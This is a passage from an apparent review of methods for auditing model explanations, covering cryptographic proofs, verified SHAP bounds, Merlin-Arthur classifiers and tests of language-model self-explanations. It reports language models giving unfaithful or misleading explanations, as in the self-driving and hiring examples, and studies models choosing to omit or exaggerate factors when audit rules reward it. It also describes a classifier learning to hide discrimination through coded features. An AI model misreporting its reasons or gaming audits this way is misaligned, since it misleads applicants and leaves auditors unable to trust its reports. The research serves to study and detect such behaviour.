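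### Proving that the explanation came from the model

Cryptography can rule out a switch between models, which cross-checks only make riskier. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank proves to an applicant that it computed an explanation from one fixed model, without revealing the model. The system uses a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment is a short string that the bank calculates from its model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that fit it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank show that it did a calculation on secret data correctly while revealing nothing else about the data.

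For a loan application, the procedure would be:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model before it receives any applications. It also publishes or commits to the settings of the explanation method.
2. The applicant sends their details and a random number. The bank adds a random number of its own, to which it has already committed, and the sum determines which artificial cases near the applicant the explanation will use. Neither side can therefore pick convenient ones.
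3. The bank runs the model on the application and on 300 nearby cases, and fits a linear rule to the results, as LIME does. The five inputs with the largest weights in that rule are the explanation.
4. The bank generates a proof that it drew the nearby cases correctly, that the committed model produced these outputs, and that the linear rule fits them about as well as any could.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the public commitment.

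The linear rule in step 3 is the list of weights *w* that minimizes:

Σ πᵢ ( f(zᵢ) − w · zᵢ )² + the sum of the absolute values of *w*

Here zᵢ is a nearby case and πᵢ is its importance, which LIME normally sets higher for closer cases. The last term pushes a weight to zero if it contributes little. Repeating the whole search for the best *w* inside a zero-knowledge proof would be very slow, so the bank instead proves that its rule brings the quantity above very close to a lower bound. This bound comes from a related calculation and holds for every *w*, so no other rule can be noticeably better.

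Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets, including Adult and the German credit data. The table lists the resources required for small neural networks.

| Cost | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

For the slowest version of standard LIME, generating the proof took about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. BorderLIME is for applicants far from the model's decision boundary. If the model refuses everyone similar to the applicant, a rule fitted to those cases explains nothing. BorderLIME moves away from the applicant in several directions until the decision changes, and explains the model at the nearest such point.

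Fidelity was measured as the share of 1,000 cases drawn near each of 50 applicants on which the linear rule and the model agreed. The versions of standard LIME differed little, and BorderLIME matched or exceeded them. This measure is one minus the local loss, except that the cases are artificial. The proof doesn't cover fidelity, so an applicant could receive a valid proof of an explanation that matches the model badly.

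A regulator could also require the bank to prove the level of agreement. Estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 cases by the bound that auditors use for Anchors. If proof time grew in proportion to the number of cases, the bank would need more than an hour to produce the proof for each letter. The networks in the test had only two layers of 16 units, and larger ones would presumably take longer.

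A correct computation also doesn't show why the bank's model is the way it is. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would take a proof of how the provider trained the model. Other researchers have worked on such proofs. The bank can also still choose whichever model and settings suit it before it commits, which worried Bordt and colleagues.

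The commitment may be more useful to an auditor than the proof about LIME. If the bank attached a proof to every decision, an auditor could run any of the earlier tests and know that all the answers came from the model the bank uses for applicants. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulation does not yet support such proofs.

### What an auditor gains from the model itself

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, the ability to send queries. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal signals, and the ability to retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access adds the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

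One argument for more access is that a model has far too many possible inputs to try. An auditor who can only query the model may find a fault, but can't establish that there is none without further assumptions. The choice of queries also affects the findings, and a developer that knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter that changes inputs before they reach the model. In some research on explanations, methods that alter inputs and record the outputs misidentified what had caused a decision.

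White-box access lets the auditor look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Besides collecting sample chats, an auditor can try to train a classifier to tell from the chatbot's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If this proves impossible, that is stronger evidence than the sample chats that politics doesn't affect the answers. An auditor could look for traces of race in a credit model in the same way. Finding traces would prove less than finding none, since a model can contain information it never uses.

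This argument is based on a survey of research, mostly about general-purpose AI systems, and does not include a trial in which auditors with different levels of access examined the same explanations. But the point about absence of faults is sound, and it applies directly to an auditor who wants to accept an explanation.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the developer's own servers, so the weights never leave them. Auditors could also work in secure rooms on site, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

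### From too little data to too much computing

An auditor who holds the model can test as many cases as a computer can handle, so the sample sizes that made audits from letters so difficult are less of an obstacle. What remains hard is checking a claim about *every* case. Suppose the bank writes that low income and high debts were enough for refusal, whatever the applicant's other details. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define such a sufficient reason as a set of inputs S for which:

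f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x), for every possible z

The inputs named in the letter keep the applicant's values, x_S, while the others can take any values, z_rest. If the model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and the letter names two, there are 2¹⁸ combinations (about 262,000), which are easy to try. With 60 inputs, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷.

The auditor can refute the bank's claim by finding one combination that changes the decision, but can confirm it only by ruling out every such combination. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies a related claim, that a model's decisions never depend on one particular input, such as the zip code. Checking this is coNP-complete for models in the form of compact logical circuits with yes-or-no inputs. A counterexample, once found, can be verified quickly, but no known method settles every such question in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. So even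 with full access, rejecting an explanation can be much easier than accepting it.

Finding a good explanation can be harder still. Bassan and colleagues describe earlier work showing that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no polynomial-time method can exist unless P equals NP. Requiring the reason to hold with only, say, 95% probability doesn't make the search easier. Suppose the model refuses 80% of people with low incomes, but only 60% of those who have also lived at one address for ten years. Adding the address history to the explanation lowers the probability of refusal. An algorithm therefore can't just start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time until the probability becomes too low, because dropping another input might raise it again.

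Bassan and colleagues prove that this approach does work for explanations of the model as a whole. They measure how likely it is, averaged over all applicants, that two people who match on the named inputs get the same decision. Naming more inputs never lowers this average. For a fixed dataset, an algorithm can therefore find, in polynomial time, a list from which nothing more can be dropped, even for a neural network. A regulator could use such a list, but it wouldn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

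These results are about the hardest cases, and a simple model can be much easier to check. Simas examined a decision tree that recognizes handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but 15 are needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Simas didn't have to try them all, because a decision tree divides the possible inputs into boxes that each have one prediction. If some blocks are left out and two boxes with different predictions still overlap on every block that is kept, the kept blocks aren't enough to determine the prediction. An auditor could check a bank's decision tree in the same way.

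The gap between 11 and 15 also shows how much a verdict depends on the cases it has to cover. Most of the 4.3 billion images look nothing like digits, so 11 blocks may be the better answer if only real handwriting matters. Similarly, if a bank's model would respond to the zip code only for combinations of details that no applicant has, an explanation that omits the zip code may be the better one for judging real applications.

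### Guaranteed limits for SHAP scores

SHAP is a good test of what computing can do, because the correct score has an exact definition. It is a weighted average of the effect of adding input *i* to every possible set S of the other inputs:

φᵢ = Σ λ(|S|) × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from a reference group. The weight λ depends on the size of S. With 20 inputs there are about a million possible sets. For neural networks, software usually estimates the scores from a sample of these sets, so an auditor whose score differs from the bank's can't be sure which is wrong.

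*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, May 2026) calculates limits that are certain to contain the exact SHAP score. Its program sorts the sets of features into groups, such as all those that include debts but not address history. For each group, it passes a range of values through the network, layer by layer, to find limits on the output. For example, a unit that computes 2a − b must give a result between −1 and 2 if a and b are both between 0 and 1. The weighted sum of the groups' limits gives limits for the SHAP score. The program then splits the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty and repeats the calculation. Once the model behaves linearly within a group, the group's upper and lower limits meet and it needs no further splitting.

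The table gives median times for the first ten test cases in each dataset, with a 600-second timeout. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the limits is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Possible sets | Trying every set | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2²⁰ | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Auto | 2²⁵ | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
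| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | Out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | Not reached |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of inputs. For one image divided into 64 blocks, which form 2⁶⁴ possible sets, the program found the exact scores in 34 seconds because the output was the same for many of the sets. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, it couldn't produce tight limits.

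The method of Boetius and colleagues can easily handle credit data with 20 inputs. If a bank's letter gives income a score of −0.6 and the auditor finds that the exact score is between −0.25 and −0.15, the letter is wrong, and the bank can't blame the difference on sampling error in the audit. The auditor needs to use the same reference group as the bank. The method doesn't resolve the objections to SHAP itself, since Günther and colleagues proved that even an exact score may reveal very little about a flexible model.

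### A model that decides only from its explanation

Merlin-Arthur classifiers require the most of a provider, because the provider has to replace its model. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, train three programs together. Arthur, the verifier, makes the decision but receives only a few features of each case. Merlin picks features that help Arthur reach the right answer, and Morgana picks features that will lead it to a wrong one. Arthur has no information about which of them sent the features, and can answer "don't know".

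Morgana is meant to prevent degenerate explanations. In the colored graphs of Azzolin and colleagues, for example, Merlin and Arthur could use the green node as a code for 0 and the violet node for 1. But every graph contains both nodes, so Morgana could send the violet one from a graph whose answer is 0, and Arthur would wrongly answer 1. Training penalizes this mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both nodes, and Merlin has to send features that really distinguish the answers.

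Two measurable quantities describe how well this works:

- Completeness is the share of cases in which Arthur gives the right answer from Merlin's features.
- Soundness is the share of cases in which Morgana fails to get a wrong answer out of Arthur, who either answers correctly or answers "don't know".

Wäldchen and colleagues use these to guarantee the precision of Merlin's features. Precision is the probability that a random case containing the feature Merlin sent has the same correct answer as the original case. With two possible answers:

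Precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / ( 1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B )

The errors ε_c and ε_s are the shortfalls from perfect completeness and soundness, each measured on the answer with the worse result. B is the ratio of the more common answer to the rarer one. α measures Morgana's success at finding persuasive features relative to Merlin's. If both errors are 5% and B, α and κ are all 1, precision is at least 90%.

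The remaining quantity, κ, is called asymmetric feature correlation, and it can make the guarantee useless. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits. The second has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of the same six fish. Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails only for the two pictures with six items, so both errors are 1/7. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help identify the class, and precision is 50%. In this example, κ is 6. With errors of 5%, a κ of 6 lowers the guaranteed precision from 90% to 71%, and a κ of 20 lowers it to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers.

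Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even where κ is large, Merlin would struggle to find the features that exploit it. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated by assuming that κ and α do not weaken it, which is encouraging, but the test was small. The assumption about α is easier to satisfy when there are few inputs, because Morgana can then try every combination. With 14 inputs, for instance, there are only 3,432 ways to pick seven.

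They also tested whether such a system could hide discrimination. Using census data, they trained it to accept only men, let Merlin send just one feature per person, and penalized Merlin for sending "sex". When they didn't require soundness, Merlin hid the discrimination by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women as a code. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A heavier penalty stopped that, and accuracy fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

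For this experiment, the researchers removed marital status and relationship from the data. If they had kept those features, Merlin could have used them to convey a person's sex. The explanation "marital status" would then have been faithful, but people would still have had to decide whether using it was discrimination.

An auditor of such a system wouldn't have to trust the provider's soundness figure. Wäldchen and colleagues propose that the auditor run its own Morgana against the provider's Arthur, which works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as powerful as the provider's Merlin. The auditor would also need assurance that the Arthur it tests makes the real decisions and receives only the selected features, which a cryptographic commitment could help provide.

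Pixels make poor explanations, and large images have too many of them for the three programs to train well. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) first turns each image into a list of concepts that people can understand. Merlin and Morgana then select a few concepts, and Arthur decides from those alone. The researchers report better performance than earlier concept-based models and pixel-based versions of the game on complex image datasets. They also found that the system relied less on shortcuts, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data but don't cause it.

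The mathematical guarantee is harder to use here because it needs values for κ and α, which Turan and colleagues acknowledge can't in general be estimated from data. Measuring precision directly requires the same selected concepts to appear in many images, and with finely graded concept scores they almost never do. Dasgupta and colleagues had the same problem with SHAP scores that never repeat. Turan and colleagues therefore use the theory to motivate their faithfulness criterion, and measure completeness and soundness in their experiments. The program that extracts the concepts is outside the game, so if it labels something wrongly, Arthur can pass both tests with an explanation that misleads the reader.

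## Can explanations from language models be audited this way?

A bank could replace its credit model with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers written requests in prose. The bank would describe the applicant in a paragraph and ask for a decision with reasons. The model might reply that it would refuse the loan because the applicant's income is low for the amount and they have only just started their job. Researchers call such a reply a self-explanation, because the model that makes the decision also explains it.

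A language model's explanation gives an auditor much less to check. The text doesn't specify which other applicants it applies to, so the auditor has no region to draw test cases from. It also doesn't specify what the model would decide at a slightly higher income, so the auditor has no rule to compare with the model. Without a region and a rule, the auditor can't calculate a local loss. A cryptographic proof wouldn't help much either, because it would show only that the bank's model wrote those words. If the bank sends the same request twice, the model may give different explanations, or even different decisions.

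### Predicting the answer to a related question

The usual substitute is to test whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. If the model refused a loan mainly because of the applicant's low income, a reader of the explanation should be able to predict that it would approve a similar applicant with a high income.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. First, a predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the model will answer the related one. The predictor then sees the explanation and guesses again. The auditor asks the model the related question and compares its answer with both guesses. The predictor can be a person or another language model. Hong and Roth (2026) used both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

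An explanation that only encodes the model's answer earns no credit under this design, because the predictor has already seen that answer in the first phase.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the comparison into a score, the normalized simulatability gain:

Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and about 82.1% with them. They improved by roughly 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, so the gain is about 35%.

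### A good average with misleading explanations in it

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families in January 2026. Six of their seven datasets were tables of records, on subjects such as heart disease, incomes and bank marketing. They turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question. The related question always described another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains questions about which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and used five language models as predictors.

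Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. This table shows five of them. The last column is the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
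| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

An auditor who accepted GPT-5.2 on its average score would also accept about 77 highly misleading explanations in every 1,000. Any mean score has this weakness unless the auditor also sets a threshold for individual cases. In one such case, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same two choices. If the auditor repeats the questions and gets the same answers, the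 auditor should reject both explanations.

Repeating the questions matters because each model answered each one only once, and some answers vary by chance. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so chance explains some of the shortfall from 100%, but not most of it. The share of highly misleading explanations isn't quite a rejection ratio, because it includes cases in which the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation.

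Explanations can also make predictions worse on a whole subject even when the average gain is positive. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on Moral Machines, so anyone who used its explanations to predict its moral choices would have done better without them.

A high score is also weak evidence that a provider's text describes what its own model did, because most of the gain can remain when the explanation comes from a model that had no part in the decision. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so nearly 90% of it remained. The drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 points in all five families. The researchers take this as evidence, perhaps rightly, that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

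Some of the gain may not come from the stated reasons. Predictors tended to overestimate how often the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. A text that only made the decision sound firm might have produced some of that drop.

The positive result did not hold on less orderly tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots, looked for surprising replies, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b. They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own surprising replies and gave the explanations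 to five predictors, none of which improved. Training the models on good explanations produced confident, specific explanations that helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues studied decisions about tidy records. A loan application is much more like those records than like an odd reply about computer code. A model's explanations of its own loan decisions might therefore be useful to a bank's applicants, even though a chatbot's account of why it made a strange mistake might be useless.

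They also point out that anyone who can query the model can run the edited question and see what the model does. An auditor with free queries therefore needs a predictor only to infer what the explanation implied the model would do, and a poor predictor can make a faithful explanation look misleading.

### Asking for a number for each factor

An auditor can avoid arguments about what a text implied by asking for numbers instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, divide the input into factors and have the model report how much each one influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. They define a factor's true influence, Δ (delta), as the probability that the answer changes when the auditor replaces that factor and leaves the rest alone. The auditor estimates it by trying *n* replacements and calculating the share *D* that changed the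 answer. The score for a report is:

Score = − the sum, over all factors, of (p − D)²

Here p is the reported influence. The best possible score is 0.

Their example is a hiring question. Candidate A, a 28-year-old White man, is on time and has three years of experience in the field. Candidate B, a 35-year-old Black woman, has five years of experience but is five minutes late. The job requires punctuality and strong qualifications. When asked who is more likely to be hired, the model selects Candidate A.

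| Factor | Reported influence | Tested influence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender, age) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Behavior (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Context (the job's requirements) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Framing of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The score is −1.00. The model's explanation was roughly accurate about identity, since replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" didn't change the answer. It overstated the effect of lateness and understated the effect of the framing. Because the auditor changes one factor at a time, the test can't detect factors that matter only in combination.

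This scoring rule rewards honesty as long as the model's report has no effect on which factors the auditor checks. The expected penalty for a factor that the auditor checks is:

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term is noise from trying only a few replacements, and it doesn't depend on the report. Suppose replacing a zip code changes a bank model's decision half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. The noise term is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The expected penalty is about 0.083 for an honest report of 0.5 and 0.333 for a report of 0. If the auditor has some fixed chance of checking each factor, an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty for every factor.

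### Why the auditor shouldn't just check the important factors

Each check takes several queries, so the auditor may be able to afford only *k* checks. It seems sensible to spend them on the factors that the model itself calls important. Zhang and colleagues study a rule that does this in proportion to the report:

Chance of checking a factor = k × p / (the sum of all the reported p)

Under this rule, the auditor never checks a factor reported as 0, so omitting a factor carries no penalty, while honestly reporting one that sometimes matters does, because of the noise.

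Suppose the bank's model has two factors. Income always changes the decision, the zip code changes it half the time, and the auditor can run only one check with three replacements. This table gives the expected penalty for an honest report (1 for income and 0.5 for the zip code) and for a report that leaves out the zip code.

| How the auditor chooses the factor | Honest report | Zip code left out |
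|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | 0.028 | 0 |
| 10% of checks at random, the rest in proportion | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 20% of checks at random, the rest in proportion | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| All checks at random | 0.042 | 0.167 |

With purely proportional checks, the best report describes income accurately and omits the zip code. The auditor then checks income every time, finds a perfect match, and never tests the zip code, which is the factor a regulator would most want to know about.

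Giving a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks is an obvious correction, but it rewards inventing influences. If a factor has no influence and the report claims an influence of p, each check earns the bonus minus p². With a bonus of 0.25, claiming an influence of 0.3 earns 0.16 per check, and any claim below 0.5 earns something. In the hiring example, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the highest-earning report would give identity and qualifications about 0.39 each, although neither affected the answer.

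Their solution is a floor, a fixed share of the audit budget that the auditor spreads over all the factors whatever the model reports. This requires no extra checks. They prove that honest reporting beats reporting nothing when the floor is above a certain level, which is usually small. In the bank example, that level is about 4%.

The proof doesn't cover leaving out just one factor. The table shows that with a 10% floor, the bank would still do better to drop the zip code than to report it honestly. Honest reporting is the better of the two only when the floor exceeds about 18%. Even with a 20% floor, the best report would slightly understate the zip code, at about 0.45. An auditor who wants exact honesty to be the best strategy has to choose every check independently of the report.

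The hiring example needs a small correction too. Zhang and colleagues state that proportional checks would lead a calculating model to report zero for everything. But each factor there either always or never changes the answer, so there is no noise, and by their own formula an honest report costs nothing either. The two reports tie. A floor breaks the tie in favor of honesty. With a 10% floor and five factors, each check has at least a 2% chance of falling on the job's requirements, so a model that hid them would expect to lose at least 0.02 per check. (They print 10%, which is the chance of a random check on any of the five.)

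### Do models respond to these incentives?

Zhang and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, which covered social stereotypes (BBQ), arithmetic (GSM8K), questions that require combining information from several paragraphs (HotpotQA), and yes-or-no questions with supporting facts (StrategyQA). The auditor tried three replacements per factor.

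They first used the measured influences to calculate what a perfectly calculating agent would report.

| How the auditor chooses | Reported truthfully | Left out | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independently of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a 10% floor, the agent reported about 98% of factors truthfully, so cases like the bank example seem to have been rare in these data. Two other standard scoring rules gave the same pattern. The figure 63.1% appears in two rows, which suggests that 63.1% of factors had no influence. If so, the agent in the first row was truthful only about those factors and left out practically all the factors that did have influence.

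Each language model received a list of possible reports, such as the truthful one and one with only zeros, along with a description of how the auditor would choose its checks. When the list also gave the expected reward for each report, the models almost always picked the report with the highest reward, which was the one with only zeros under proportional checks and the truthful one under independent checks. When they had to work out the rewards from the description, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it was the best choice.

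The first of those results proves little about strategy, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown. In longer games, where the models saw their scores after each round, proportional checks did lead to more omissions. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. For an audit, it hardly matters whether the model can work out the incentives, because the provider can work them out and decides how to train and instruct the model.

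The models' ordinary reports, made without any such game, averaged from 0.458 on StrategyQA to 0.965 on GSM8K, rescaled so that 1 is perfect. These figures are less informative than they look, because a report that identifies no evidence can also score well. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. If only those two mattered, a report of all zeros would score 0.80, slightly above the five models' average of 0.783.

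One case from BBQ shows what a floor is meant to catch and how easily a check can mislead. Helen and John interviewed for an engineering job. Helen did badly on the math questions, and John did very well. Asked who is good at math, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and reported that gender had no influence. Replacing the gender changed the answer, so Zhang and colleagues count this as a hidden influence. But for this benchmark, their replacements swap attributes between the two people. If the swap made Helen the one who did well, even an unbiased model would have changed its answer. An auditor would have to read the altered question before concluding that gender had a hidden influence.

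### Leaving out a reason and citing a false one

Omitting the zip code and falsely citing qualifications are different faults. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. Sufficiency tests can reveal omissions, and necessity tests can reveal falsely cited factors.

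They illustrate omission with an older experiment on GPT-3.5. The model had to choose the better-qualified nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason.

Mayne and colleagues give examples of both faults. GPT-5.2's principle of not swerving was a false citation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation had an omission. The model predicted that a White woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000, and it gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction when the description changed to a divorced Black woman, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both details changed at once, so the test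 can't show which of them mattered.

Luo and colleagues propose a way to reduce omissions that changes the decision instead of the explanation:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second language model lists the pieces of information in the question and marks those that the explanation credits.
3. The second model deletes everything else from the question.
4. The first model answers the shortened question without seeing the original, and this new answer and explanation are the ones the user gets.

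If a bank's explanation mentioned only income and debts, the auditor would rerun the model on a description without the zip code. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's weights or to know beforehand which influences the explanation might omit.

They tested the method on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that the user prefers one answer. They measured the correlation between how strongly each piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanations credited it. On questions where the hint changed the model's answer, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The gain in predictability rose from −0.08 to 0.21 for Qwen and from −0.19 to 0.13 for Gemma, though with wide margins of error.

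Planted hints are an easy case because deleting one leaves a normal question. Results on 100 BBQ questions were more modest. The number of hidden influences fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B but didn't fall for Qwen3.5-9B. This was because the 9B model attributed its answer to different things each time, so the method deleted different things each time.

The method does nothing about false citations. If an explanation cites years of experience that didn't affect the model's answer, the experience stays in the question and the false reason can stay in the explanation. Luo and colleagues got some improvement by also splitting each question into smaller ones that the model answered separately. This combination reduced false citations from 25 to 12 for Qwen3.5-27B.

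An auditor should expect two further problems if a bank adopts the method. First, the remaining details may still reveal what the second model deleted. For example, a job history might include maternity leave. Second, if an explanation lists every detail in the application as a reason for the decision, step 3 deletes nothing and the decision would stay the same. The auditor would therefore need to limit how much an explanation may name, as with other explanations.

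### Are these tests suitable for self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Their position paper contains no experiments, but its objections are serious for anyone who wants to accept or reject a single explanation.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a changed answer after an edit may be due to chance. Running each version of a prompt many times removes much of this problem. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 replies to each version. In their main tests, they counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it changed the rate by 15 or less. A bank's auditor could do the same. The result would show how often the model refuses such an applicant,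 but the applicant would want to know more than that about their own refusal.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that changes as trivial as removing a comma can alter a model's answer. An auditor can measure this effect by making harmless edits for comparison. If deleting a comma changes the decision as often as changing the zip code does, the auditor can't conclude anything from the zip-code test. Average scores are fairly stable under small changes in wording. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B's gains stayed between 26% and 30% across three versions of the instructions. Results for single factors are less stable. When Zhang and colleagues reworded their replacements, the average scores hardly changed, but the measured influence of individual factors changed noticeably. An auditor who rejects an explanation based on one wording of the test could therefore easily be wrong.

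A third objection is that when the input is altered, a model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, or react because the edited text reads strangely. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly answer the first point themselves, noting that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that can be evidence against the explanation. Mayne and colleagues showed that using real records avoids strange texts, but this works only where the auditor has enough similar records to choose from.

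All this rests on their doubt that a model has any access to the process that produced its answer. The evidence is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and about the other, and neither was better at predicting itself. An auditor doesn't need to settle this question, because a claim that more income would have changed the decision is true or false regardless of how the model came to write it.

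Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge self-explanations by whether they help people decide and act. But they accept that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If an explanation leads an applicant to plan a year of saving, somebody still needs to resubmit the application several times with the higher savings and see what the model decides.
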